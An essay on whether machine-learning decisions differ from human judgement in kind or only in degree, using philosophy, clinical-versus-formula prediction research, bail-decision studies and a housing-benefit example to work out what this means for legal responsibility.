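# Does AI decision-making differ from human judgement in kind or in degree, and what follows for legal responsibility

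## The question and the parts of a decision

Courts, employers, banks, schools and public agencies increasingly use machine-learning systems to make decisions about people, or to help officials make them. A machine-learning system (a model, for short) is software that derives its rule for turning inputs into outputs from data, whereas a programmer writes an ordinary program's rules by hand. When a model turns down a loan or a benefit claim, lawyers must apply rules that legislators and judges made for human decision-makers. Whether those rules still fit depends partly on how closely a model's way of deciding resembles a person's, and there are two broad views on that.

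On the first view, people and machines do the same sort of thing. An official who assesses a claim takes in facts, gives some more weight than others and arrives at a result. A model does the same, but faster, with many more variables and without getting tired. The official's weighing, like the model's, is hard to inspect, because no one can look inside the official's head. The legal scholars Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, treat the choice as one between "human algorithms" and digital ones. If this view is right, the law needs adjustment more than new concepts. A faster decision-maker with a wider reach may call for closer checks, but the existing concepts of fault, reasons and review would still apply.

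The second view, which Solove and Matsumi (2024) defend in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, is that machines decide in a fundamentally different way from people. A person who reads a claimant's file understands it as an account of somebody's life, can be moved by hardship, and can ask whether a refusal would be right. A model has only the quantities that somebody chose to record, and more data and computing power would not give it these human abilities. Legal rules that presuppose an intention, a reason or an exercise of discretion could then not be applied to the machine, so courts or legislators would have to look for a responsible person elsewhere or write a different rule.

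### Degree, kind and thresholds

The vocabulary for this dispute comes from an older one about how human beings differ from other animals. The American philosopher Mortimer Adler devoted a 1967 book and a lecture of the same year to that question. The lecture is reprinted as Adler (2007), in *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes*. Adler's later work *Intellect* (reissued in 2020) restates the definitions in their simplest form. Two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it, as two triangles may differ in area. They differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as a triangle has angles and a circle does not. One such property is enough. Finding more makes us surer that the difference is one of kind, but does not make the difference greater.

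Some differences in kind grow out of differences in degree. Water is the standard example. Water heated from 20 to 90 degrees Celsius is still liquid, but at about 100 degrees (at sea level) it boils, and the vapour spreads to fill whatever container holds it, which the liquid did not do. Only heat has been added. The molecules move faster, and past a certain point that difference in speed gives the water a new property. Adler called a difference of this sort superficial. In *Identity and "The Difference"*, the philosopher Judith Economos (1968) defined it almost as a formula. Let P be a graded property such as temperature and c its critical value. If x is above c and y below it, and this explains why x has some further property Q and y does not, then x and y differ in kind with respect to Q, but only superficially.

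A difference in kind is radical if no underlying difference of degree explains it. Adler believed that human beings differ radically from other animals, and he acknowledged how odd that would be. He declined to give an example from the rest of nature because he was fairly confident that someone would find an underlying difference of degree.

Two of Economos's doubts about the whole scheme matter here. The first is that a difference in kind can be trivial. By Adler's definition, a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one, so a property that a machine lacks must also matter for the purpose at hand. The second is that an apparent lack can come from how we define a word. A single molecule has no temperature because nobody has defined temperature for single molecules, and no experiment on a molecule would reveal the lack. Some claims that machines cannot "judge" or "understand" may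 likewise be true because of how we use those verbs.

Adler proposed a test for telling a superficial difference from a radical one. Descartes had said that he would believe matter can think once a machine could hold a free-ranging conversation. Alan Turing later turned this challenge into a game in which an interrogator reads typed answers and has to tell machine from human. Adler conceded that if a machine could play well enough to leave the interrogator guessing, matter alone would be enough for conceptual thought, and the human difference would be superficial. Repeated failure would make a radical difference more probable but would not prove it.

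Machines have since done rather well at the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants talk with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. Participants chose GPT-4.5, prompted to play a humanlike character, as the person 73% of the time. In Finland, the researchers behind *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) had expected language and culture to make the test harder for the machine, but judges gave 17 correct and 16 incorrect final verdicts in 36 games and were undecided in three, which is about what guessing would produce. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's instructions more closely in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, and only one participant mistook the machine for the human. However, they used GPT-4, an older model than GPT-4.5, so their result is better evidence about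 how the rules affect the test than about what machines can now do.

By the standard Adler set in advance, the case for a radical difference has weakened. One can reject the test on the grounds that fluent conversation proves less than Adler supposed. But even if a machine passes it, superficial differences could remain. A program that scores benefit claims cannot converse, and it may lack much that a benefits officer has even if both are purely material.

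Adler argued that if human beings differed from everything else only in degree, there would be no tenable line between persons and things, and so no principled objection to treating some people as things. If the difference were superficial, we could still count everyone able to give and receive reasons as a person. But he thought free choice requires a non-physical kind of cause, so these persons would lack free choice and therefore moral responsibility in the full sense. In his view, only a radical difference would secure that responsibility. The weak step in this argument is from "wholly physical" to "not free". Many philosophers hold that a physical being chooses freely enough to be responsible when it acts on its own reasons without compulsion, so for them a superficial difference is enough for moral responsibility.

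In an earlier lecture, *The difference it makes*, Adler (1966) argued against the view that none of this matters for practice. People who hold that view think that how we treat men and animals need not depend on how the two differ, since we can always find some other justification. Adler replied that such justifications are too easy to find, because someone who wants to protect all human beings can appeal to species membership, and someone who wants to enslave some of them can appeal to superior ability.

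### Lines across a continuum

Lawyers are generally more comfortable with differences of degree. In *Haddock v. Haddock* (1906), the U.S. Supreme Court held that New York did not have to honour a divorce that a husband had obtained in Connecticut against his absent wife. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented. Responding to a suggestion that the case differed from an earlier one in degree, he wrote that he was the last man to object to a distinction on that ground, because most distinctions are of that sort and "none the worse for it". His example was burglary in Massachusetts, which had to be committed at night. Night legally began one hour after sunset, so a break-in thirty seconds after that point was burglary, but one a minute earlier was not. Holmes reasoned that once we admit night differs from day, somebody has to fix the point where day ends.

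Holmes thought that a line had to be drawn between two poles that everyone admits are opposed, such as night and day, and that the case on one side had to lie a little nearer to its pole than the nearest case on the other side. He thought the majority's line failed this test. He saw no reason why the courts of a husband's home state should have more power over a marriage because the couple had once spent a month there together.

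A legislature may therefore treat automated and human decisions differently even if they differ only in degree, as long as it can identify the contrast on which it bases the distinction. Adler's warning still has some force when the question is who counts as a person, because people who draw a line can also redraw it to exclude others. It has much less force against a rule about, for example, which refusals an official must review before they are sent.

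### How a model reaches an outcome

One example can serve for the rest of the discussion. A tenant applies to her local authority for housing benefit, a payment towards her rent. The authority has to establish whether she qualifies, which depends mainly on her household's income and who lives with her.

Suppose that the authority wants a model to do this. It has, let us say, 50,000 old claims that investigators have since checked, so it knows in each case whether the claimant really qualified. It turns every claim into a row of 300 numbers, or variables: declared income, household size, months at the address, previous claims and so on. A simple model multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

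score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₀x₃₀₀))

Here the x's are the variables, the w's are their weights and b is a constant. At the start the weights are arbitrary, so the scores are useless. The training software compares each score with the known answer (1 for a claimant who did not qualify, 0 for one who did), measures the overall error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this until the error stops falling. The engineers then test the model on old claims that they kept out of the training, to see whether the patterns it found in the training cases also hold in others. Larger models, such as neural networks, chain together many sums of this type, but training them works the same way. Nobody writes down how much any variable, such as a recent change of address, should count.

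If the model is well calibrated, about 81 of every 100 claimants with a score of 0.81 do not qualify. Somebody still has to decide how high a score must be before the authority refuses, and that threshold depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. If *r* is the harm of refusing a person who qualifies and *p* is the harm of paying a person who does not, refusing does less expected harm than paying when the score is above *r* / (*r* + *p*). An authority that considers a wrongful refusal three times as bad as a wrongful payment should set its threshold at 3 / (3 + 1), or 0.75. At that threshold, our tenant gets nothing with a score of 0.81, while her neighbour gets the full benefit with a score of 0.74.

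A small difference of degree in the score therefore becomes a difference in kind in the outcome when it crosses the threshold, which people set. A model can learn from the old claims how likely it is that a tenant does not qualify, but not how much worse it is to leave a family without rent money than to overpay one.

Developers train a language model, the type of system behind chatbots, on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that might follow, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. When asked to assess our tenant's claim, it produces a paragraph, possibly with a recommendation and reasons, where the scoring model produces a number. The scoring model gives identical claims identical scores, while a language model may word its answer differently on a second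 run, or even reach a different result. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that a language model's judgement is "simply the next-token distribution conditioned on context", with no evaluation of truth or moral weight behind it. The quoted phrase is a fair description of the output, but it doesn't follow that no such evaluation takes place, because we can infer little about a computation from the form of its output. Developers also now train these models further, rewarding correct or preferred answers and not only likely ones.

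### One claim, three refusals

The tenant's claim can fail in three ways:

- (a) An officer reads the file, perhaps speaks to the tenant, and refuses the claim.
- (b) The model computes a score from its 300 variables, the score exceeds the threshold, and the system sends out the refusal with no person looking at it.
- (c) An officer reads the file with the model's score on the screen, and refuses the claim.

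The tenant may receive the same letter in each case. But *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that some legal rules distinguish fully automated decisions, such as (b), from partly automated ones, such as (c).

Assessing each of them also requires different evidence. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, separates three questions: how accurately a tool predicts, how its predictions compare with people's, and how its advice affects judges' decisions. Good results on the first two are weak evidence about the third. Dyevre finds that decision aids have so far had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions. An accurate model in version (b) therefore does not guarantee better refusals in version (c).

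### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose the refusal was wrong and the tenant lost her home. The question of who is responsible then has several meanings. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished them with a story about a sea captain, which Karin Boxer goes through sense by sense in Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew because that was the duty of his post, which is role-responsibility. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, which is causal responsibility. He blamed the winter storms in the same sense, so a thing without a mind can be causally responsible. The doctors considered him sane and so responsible for his actions, which is a matter of capacity. The courts held him responsible for negligence and for the loss of life and property, and he is morally responsible for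 the deaths. Hart counted these last two as legal and moral forms of liability.

In version (b), the model clearly helped cause the refusal, just as the storms may have helped cause the wreck. Whether it can be more than a cause is a separate question. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), which applies Hart's scheme to AI, holds that a system can have tasks but not duties, because it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent.

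Moral responsibility requires more than causation. On an account that goes back to Aristotle, and which *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) takes as its starting point, a person must also have acted freely and known what they were doing. Liability, the legal duty to pay compensation or undergo punishment, can exist without either condition. Under strict liability a defendant pays without having been at fault, and under vicarious liability an employer pays for what an employee did. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* calls causal responsibility a necessary condition of legal liability, whereas *What's my role?* (2024), on safety-critical AI systems, points out that a person can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the harm. The two claims are compatible if someone must have caused the harm, but not necessarily the person held liable.

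Accountability, which Hart does not list separately, is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. For the officer, that is a supervisor or a tribunal. This duty depends on the ability to account for oneself by offering a justification or an excuse, which the legal philosopher John Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, considers the most basic form of responsibility. The account may be poor, as long as it is intelligible as a person's reasons. An authority can owe the tenant an explanation even if nobody there was to blame, and it can compensate her without explaining anything. There may also be harms for which no person meets the usual conditions of responsibility. This is called a responsibility gap.

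### Taking the decision apart

Ordinary speech treats the refusal as one event. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, separates forming a judgement, which many people and machines may share in, from the authorisation that commits an organisation to act, and separates both from the duty to account for it afterwards. For a comparison between the officer and the model, a somewhat finer division is useful:

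- weighing evidence: which facts about the tenant enter, and how much each one counts;
- learning: where the officer's or the model's way of treating claims came from, and whether it involves understanding them;
- erring: what sorts of mistake each makes, and how far a mistake spreads;
- giving reasons: whether what the tenant hears is what actually led to the refusal;
- making exceptions: whether anyone or anything can notice that the usual rule would be wrong in her case;
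- answering for the result: who has to justify the refusal, and who bears the consequences.

The answer need not be the same for each part. Under Adler's definitions, things that differ in kind in one respect can differ only in degree in others. The model might weigh evidence much as the officer does, only with more variables, and still be unable to take responsibility for anything. Legal rules also depend on different parts of a decision. A duty to give reasons depends on what the decision-maker can explain, while a strict liability rule may require payment to the tenant however the refusal came about.

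## Weighing evidence

Both the officer and the model have to turn a set of facts about the tenant into a single conclusion. The case for a difference of degree is strongest in this part of a decision. Psychologists have compared experts with formulas at this task since at least the 1950s, and the formulas have usually done as well or better.

### Human algorithms

In *Digital Versus Human Algorithms*, published in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese and Lai define an algorithm as a series of steps used to reach a result, which includes cooking recipes and equations as well as computer programs. The definition also covers human decision-making, since the brain works through networks of neurons, and officials who decide together follow the steps that statutes and procedural rules lay down. By this definition, government has always run on algorithms, and the human ones are prone to bias and lapses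 of memory. An agency considering a digital algorithm should therefore compare it with the officials who now do the work, not with a perfect decision-maker.

They support automation only if an agency can state its goal precisely enough to measure whether the system achieves it, has relevant, up-to-date data, and checks that the system improves on the existing process. The agency should also plan for accountability, dealing with private contractors and public participation. In the housing benefit example, the goal is fairly easy to state if the authority wants to identify claimants who do not qualify, but much harder if it wants to prevent hardship.

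The definition of an algorithm is too broad to show that officers and models differ only in degree. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, give the example of a commuter who takes public transport unless a taxi would save more than 20 minutes. They note that this is an algorithm in a sense, though the commuter would hardly call it one. Officers and models can both meet so broad a definition and still differ in kind, as a horse and a tractor do although both can pull a plough. The practical advice still holds, because it is sensible to ask whether the officer or the model performs better even if they differ in kind. But to show that they differ only in degree, we would need evidence that people combine facts in something like the way a formula does.

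### Experts against formulas

In 1954, the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of making a prediction from the same information. In clinical prediction, an expert forms an overall judgement from the information, while in statistical prediction, a formula combines it. Meehl reviewed the studies that had tried both and found that the formulas predicted better. Twenty-five years later, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes still found no study in which experts had beaten a formula when both used the same codable information. The finding may not hold when an expert also has information that nobody has coded, as an officer who has spoken to the tenant might.

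One of Dawes's examples comes from his own department at the University of Oregon, whose admissions committee had rated applicants for graduate study. The ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty's later opinion of the students (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A formula that weighted test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38. The committee's figure rests on only 23 students, so the size of the gap is unreliable, but studies typically find that formulas do better than people and that both correlations are low. When a dean objected that doubling almost nothing still leaves almost nothing, Dawes replied that the dean was assuming, without evidence, that somebody could predict what the formula missed.

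The formulas worked even without good weights. When Dawes put the three Oregon variables on a common scale and added them up, the correlation was 0.48. He and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, also tried random weights, fixing only the sign so that better grades always counted in an applicant's favour. Across five data sets, these random formulas predicted at least as well on average as the human judges, and equal weights beat the average judge in every set. This works because moderate changes in the weights hardly change the ranking. If X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80.

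Human experts were still essential for choosing the variables and knowing whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. Dawes thought people were good at this but bad at combining the variables. He cites a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded various features and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients would live, but a statistical formula combining the features those doctors had recorded did.

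This suggests that the answer for the housing officer depends on the task. She combines the recorded facts roughly as a formula does, but less well. She or someone like her also decides which facts are worth recording, a job that the formulas in these studies did not do at all. Training software can now do part of that job, because it can give a useless variable a weight close to zero, but a scoring model's variables still come from a list that people drew up.

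### The lens model

Experts could do worse than formulas because they use the wrong weights or because they apply good weights unevenly. An equation known as the lens model equation separates the two. Kenneth Hammond brought it into the study of judgement, according to Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*. Hammond's teacher Egon Brunswik had compared judging to looking through a lens: the officer cannot see directly whether the tenant qualifies, only a set of cues such as her declared income. In a later form of the equation,

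r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

where, for an officer who has judged many claims:

- r is the correlation between the officer's judgements and the truth, that is, how accurate she is.
- Re is the correlation between the truth and the best possible weighted sum of the cues. It measures how far such a sum can predict who qualifies.
- Rs is the correlation between the officer's own judgements and the weighted sum that fits them best. It measures how closely she follows a formula of this type.
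- G is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is high if the officer's weights work about as well as the best ones.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the officer picks up something true that no weighted sum of the cues captures.

If G is 0.9, Re is 0.7, Rs is 0.8 and C is 0, the officer's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.50. The weighted sum that best fits her judgements can be calculated without data on which claimants actually qualified. It has the same weights, so G and Re stay the same, but it applies them with perfect consistency, so Rs becomes 1 and accuracy rises to 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63.

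With these numbers, she would do better than her own model only if C, which measures one kind of insight, exceeded about 0.29.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested whether a model of a clinician's judgement could be more accurate than the clinician. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each used the 11 scores of a personality questionnaire to rate 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic. The hospitals had already diagnosed each patient as psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a model, a weighted sum of the scores, to each psychologist's ratings without using the diagnoses, and then checked both the ratings and the model against the diagnoses. The model was more accurate than the psychologist it was based on for 86% of the psychologists. When he built each model from only a tenth of the patients and compared the two on the rest, the figure was 72%.

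The margin was small, though, with the typical psychologist scoring 0.28 and the typical model 0.31. C averaged 0.08, so the psychologists noticed a little that a weighted sum would miss, but they lost more accuracy through inconsistency than they gained. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings scored 0.35, and modelling that average did not improve the score, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the noise in the individual ratings.

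Dawes knew of one published exception, in which people predicted better than models of their own judgement. In a 1976 study by Robert Libby, bank loan officers predicted which firms would go bankrupt and were right about 74% of the time, against 72% for models of those officers. Goldberg then rescaled some skewed financial ratios in the data, and most of the models outperformed the officers. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, was more accurate than either the officers or the models, at 80%.

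If a formula modelled on an expert's judgement outperforms her, the difference between them looks very much like one of degree, because both give weight to the same cues and the formula does so more consistently.

### Bail decisions in New York

The early studies had an easily missed weakness. A college sees how the students it admitted turned out, but not how the rejected ones would have done. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, uses small loans as an example. If a loan officer approved an application that a model would have refused, the lender can check whether the borrower repaid. If the officer refused an application that the model would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record. Suppose that officers refused 30 of 100 applicants and the model would have accepted ten of those 30. Those ten loans could have led to anywhere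 from zero to ten extra defaults. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it affects any comparison in which earlier human decisions determined which outcomes anyone could observe.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) examines bail decisions in New York City. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will await trial at home or in jail. Under state law, judges were to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers chose bail because it depends almost entirely on a prediction. Sentencing would have been a poor test because judges also consider deterrence, retribution and remorse, so a better forecast of reoffending would not show that the sentence was wrong.

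The researchers had records of 758,027 defendants from 2008 to 2013. They set some aside for a final check, trained a model on 443,751 cases and tested it on a further 110,938. The model consisted of many decision trees, each a short sequence of questions about a defendant's record, current charge and age. Each new tree corrected some of the earlier trees' error. Among the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, judges released 48.5%, and 56.3% of those released missed a court date.

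To test whether the judges had knowingly accepted the risk, the researchers compared strict and lenient judges, who see similar defendants because cases go more or less to whoever is on duty. They began with the people released by the most lenient fifth of judges, whose behaviour was on record, and asked whom a stricter judge should jail next. Stricter judges jailed an additional 13.0% of defendants and had 18.7% fewer missed court dates. Jailing people in order of the model's risk scores would have achieved the same reduction with an additional 6.3% jailed. Greater tolerance of risk therefore does not fully explain the judges' decisions, because they also ranked defendants differently from the model, and less accurately.

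The study's best-known figures depend on a stronger assumption, that jailed defendants would have behaved like similar defendants whom judges had released. The researchers estimate that if the model had made all the decisions, about 25% fewer defendants would have missed court with the same number in jail, or about 42% fewer could have gone to jail with no more missed court dates. The conclusion changed little even under fairly extreme assumptions about what the judges could see and the data did not record, but the size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. In a later study of New York judges, reported in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of them make systematic prediction mistakes. That estimate is compatible with many judges predicting reasonably well.

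Kleinberg and colleagues also in effect repeated Goldberg's experiment by training a second model to predict whether the judges would release each defendant, with no information about who later came to court. This "predicted judge" also ranked defendants better than the real judges. One group of judges had reduced missed court dates by 9.9% by jailing an additional 6.6% of defendants. Jailing the same number in the predicted judge's order would have reduced missed court dates by 13.4%. Real judges saw more than the model, including how defendants behaved and what they wore, but on average this extra information made their predictions worse.

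### Twenty-one magistrates in Texas

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether simple formulas can reproduce judges' decisions, using 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Each decision was between a personal bond, which lets a defendant go home without paying, and a secured bond, which requires money. For each magistrate, the researchers looked for a decision tree at most five questions deep. For 17 of the 21, such a tree reproduced at least 85% of the decisions it was tested on. The defendant's age mattered for every magistrate, and the number of previous warrants mattered for 19.

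Those percentages are too favourable. The researchers first removed the cases that none of a magistrate's best-fitting trees could predict, about 18% of the total, which was bound to raise the trees' scores. On all the cases, the best trees were right about 60% to 99% of the time, depending on the magistrate. Most decisions also went the same way, so guessing "secured bond" every time would have been right in 82.5% of all the cases, although for some magistrates the trees did predict both outcomes well.

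The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of the removed cases and found clerical errors, charges from other counties, and details that had come up at the hearing but were not in the data. They classify all of this as noise. But in one pair of family assault cases with similar recorded facts, the magistrate granted a personal bond in the first and refused it in the second because the second attack had been much more violent. That magistrate was weighing relevant evidence that the dataset did not contain. The New York finding that unrecorded information hurt predictions is an average over many cases and kinds of information, so it does not show that the severity of an assault is a bad thing to consider. The Texas study cannot settle the point either, because the researchers did not check what the defendants went on to do.

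The Texas study shows fairly clearly that the magistrates were not all following the same rule. If they were following algorithms, nearly every magistrate had a different one. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate decided them alike 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time, which is little better than chance for a choice between two outcomes.

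### Faster and across more variables

A model's speed affects how many claims it can handle, and leaves the weighing of any one claim as it was.

Suppose the officer considers ten facts about a claimant, each either true or false. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, and over a long career she may well meet most of the common ones. With 300 such facts there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. The authority's 50,000 old claims cover practically none of them, and even all the claims anyone will ever make would cover practically none. No model can therefore learn a separate answer for each combination, so it has to assume some regularity in how the variables work together.

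The simple scoring model assumes that the effects of its variables add up, so a patient officer could do the calculation for our tenant with a pencil. This is the same weighing the officer already does, with more variables.

More flexible models also learn how one fact changes the significance of another. A recent move might mean little on its own but quite a lot if the claimant's declared income fell in the same month. Three hundred variables form 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million groups of three. Experts use combinations like these too, but human working memory holds only a handful of variables at a time. A flexible model can use thousands of combinations if it has enough past cases to distinguish real patterns from accidental ones.

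The difference between using ten variables and using 300 is one of degree. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a dataset is "wide" because of the range of possible formulas, not the number of variables. Ten true-or-false facts already make that range enormous. They can combine in 1,024 ways, and a rule assigns "pay" or "refuse" to each combination, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits. Neither the officer nor a model with ten variables could search through them all, so both use fairly simple rules. A model with a lot of data can use less simple rules.

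The extra complexity also improves predictions less than one might expect. In the New York study, the decision trees' gain over the judges was 25% larger than that of logistic regression, a weighted sum like the one in our housing benefit example, so the weighted sum alone delivered about four-fifths of the improvement. More variables do not guarantee better predictions either. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have consulted for more than a million defendants, uses over 130 variables, but according to *Psychological AI* it predicts no better than online workers with little or no experience of the task.

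Still, once a calculation involves enough combinations, nobody can check it by reading through it or follow how the facts about one tenant led to her score. In Economos's terms, this is a superficial difference in kind, because the new property results from an increase in a graded one, the number of combinations. The difference matters a good deal for giving reasons, but it doesn't change the weighing itself, since the model is still doing the same sort of arithmetic.

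### Matching results without matching the process

Almost all of this evidence concerns results. It shows that a formula can match or improve on experts' conclusions, but not that experts use a formula. *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960), which helped to start the practice of modelling experts, argues that even if a model predicted someone's judgements perfectly, we could not conclude that we had discovered the mental process. Suppose that a judge's ratings always equal X + Y, where neither is negative. They then also equal the square root of X² + 2XY + Y², so we cannot tell from the ratings which calculation the judge performs, or whether the judge performs any. Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate and so have the same chemical formula, but their crystals have different structures.

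An experiment that both Goldberg and Dawes discuss shows how misleading a good fit can be. The experimenters gave each ellipse in a set a value by multiplying its size, shape and shade of grey together in pairs and adding the products. Yet an equally weighted sum of the three properties had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values, so someone who knew the values but not the formula would have been very confident of the wrong explanation.

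The bail data from Texas have a similar difficulty. For one magistrate, the researchers found 1,188 different small decision trees that fitted the decisions about equally well, and the magistrate can be following at most one of them. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* reanalysed Meehl's data with formulas that take into account how widely a patient's scores are scattered, and these fitted the clinicians' judgements better than a weighted sum did. Earlier researchers had failed to find such patterns partly because they lacked good formulas to test for them.

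Experts' accounts of their own methods are not very reliable either. Hoffman describes a psychologist who judged how sociable people were from eight test scores and said that he looked for overall patterns, with certain scores interacting in pairs. A formula built to match this description had a correlation of 0.88 with his ratings, while a simple weighted sum reached 0.91. Hoffman suspected that people like to think of themselves as more complex than they are. His own objection applies here too, since a slightly better fit does not prove that the psychologist was adding up weighted scores. But the result makes it hard to base the case for a difference in kind on experts' reports of how they think.

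The research on experts and formulas therefore supports a difference of degree in results, but leaves open whether the processes differ in kind. A supporter of Coglianese and Lai can reply that the law is usually concerned with results. If the authority wrongly refuses the tenant, it owes her the same money whether the officer added, compared patterns or followed a hunch. One can measure how often refusals are wrong, how long claimants wait, whether similar claims receive similar answers and whether refusals fall more heavily on one group, all without knowing anything about the process. One can sometimes reduce such a disparity too. In the New York simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues capped the numbers of black and Hispanic defendants in jail at the levels the judges had produced, and lost almost none of the model's advantage. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai (2022)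 conclude that nothing in existing American administrative law intrinsically prevents agencies from replacing human judgement with an automated system, provided they do so responsibly.

The reply works for rules about results, but some rules concern how a decision came about. Two officers might refuse the same claims for different reasons, one because of the claimants' declared income and the other out of dislike for people from certain streets, where incomes happen to be low. A court reviewing the second officer's refusals may set them aside because of the motive, even if most of the claimants did not qualify. A formula that reproduces the refusals would fit both officers, so it could not help the court tell them apart.

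## What a model learns and whether it understands

People who think machines decide in a fundamentally different way from humans can accept all the research on experts and formulas. Their argument is about how the officer and the model came to treat claims as they do, and whether either understands what a claim is about.

### What numbers leave out

Solove and Matsumi argue that before a scoring model can use a fact about our tenant, somebody has to turn it into a number, and facts that are hard to convert tend to be left out. A database might show that she moved three times in two years, but not that she was leaving a violent partner. They cite the political scientist James Scott, who described how institutions make people "legible" by simplifying them. Their own example is the ranking of American law schools by the magazine U.S. News & World Report. Some schools withheld their data in protest,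 and the magazine continued the ranking with an even simpler formula.

That example also shows that the habit is older than machine learning, since the magazine's editors chose to reduce each school to a number. A benefits officer who works from a form with twelve boxes similarly reduces each claimant to a few facts. The objection is therefore to relying on thin information, whether a person or a machine does it. It has less force against a language model, which can read the tenant's whole letter. The software converts the letter into tokens and then into numbers, but this preserves what the letter says about the violent partner. The model may or may not give that fact its proper significance.

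Solove and Matsumi's other main argument is about emotion. They follow the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who holds that emotions involve an awareness of what is valuable or important. On this view, an officer who feels uneasy about refusing a family in January has noticed something important about the case. An algorithm can produce the words of an uneasy person without feeling anything.

Even if that is right, the feeling could matter for two different reasons. It may help the officer notice relevant facts, in which case a model might detect them in some other way, and we can test whether it does. Or it may matter in itself that somebody who can feel for the tenant decides her claim, and greater accuracy would not meet that concern. The evidence on noticing is mixed, since the New York judges, who could see the defendants, predicted worse on average than a model without that information.

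### Seven stages of judgement

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* makes the most detailed case for a difference in kind, focusing on language models. It divides human judgement into seven stages and argues that a language model does something different at each one.

| Stage | What people bring to it | What a language model has, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|
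| Taking in information | Sight, hearing, tone of voice, social cues | Text, without tone or gesture |
| Making sense of the situation | Recognition of people, intentions and threats | A mechanical division of the text into tokens |
| Drawing on memory and concepts | Remembered events, an intuitive grasp of objects and minds | Statistical associations between words |
| Emotion, motivation and goals | Concerns that give thinking a direction | Calculation, with no aims of its own |
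| Reasoning | Ideas about causes and about what would otherwise have happened | Correlations within the text |
| Checking one's own certainty | Doubt, and the option of withholding judgement | No internal signal of doubt, and an output every time |
| Judging in the light of values | Commitments, and real consequences for being wrong | The most probable next words, at no cost to itself |

The evidence supports some stages much better than others. A text-only model plainly has no access to tone of voice. The claim about certainty is more doubtful. Even the simple scoring model quantifies its uncertainty, and if it is well calibrated, a score of 0.81 is more informative than an officer's "probably". But that model cannot detect that our tenant's circumstances are unlike any in its training data. A language model can answer "I don't know". The paper dismisses such answers as mere wording, but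 one could check whether they are more frequent when the model would have been wrong.

The paper also describes text generation as a random walk, in which each step adds a likely continuation to the text so far. It argues that nothing in the walk separates true continuations from false ones, and that a larger model only makes the walk smoother. Like the paper's remark about next-token distributions, this describes the output, not what produced it, and would apply equally well to the officer's letters. To support a difference in kind, the paper has to rely on its more specific claim that a model's probabilities come from correlation without any grasp of causes.

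### The asthma rule

A medical project from the mid-1990s is still the clearest illustration of what can go wrong when a model learns only correlations. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe how researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The mistake came about in five steps:

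1. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care.
2. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general.
3. The records showed who had asthma and who died. In the dataset that Caruana and colleagues later reanalysed, none of the 46 variables showed whether a patient had received intensive care.
4. The training software found that asthma went with survival, so the models treated it as a sign of low risk.
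5. A hospital that relied on those scores might have sent asthmatic patients home, without the treatment that had kept them alive.

The models had correctly estimated how likely such patients were to die with the care they usually received, but the hospital needed to know how likely they were to die without that care. Ten times as many records of the same kind would have made the first estimate more precise but would not have provided the second.

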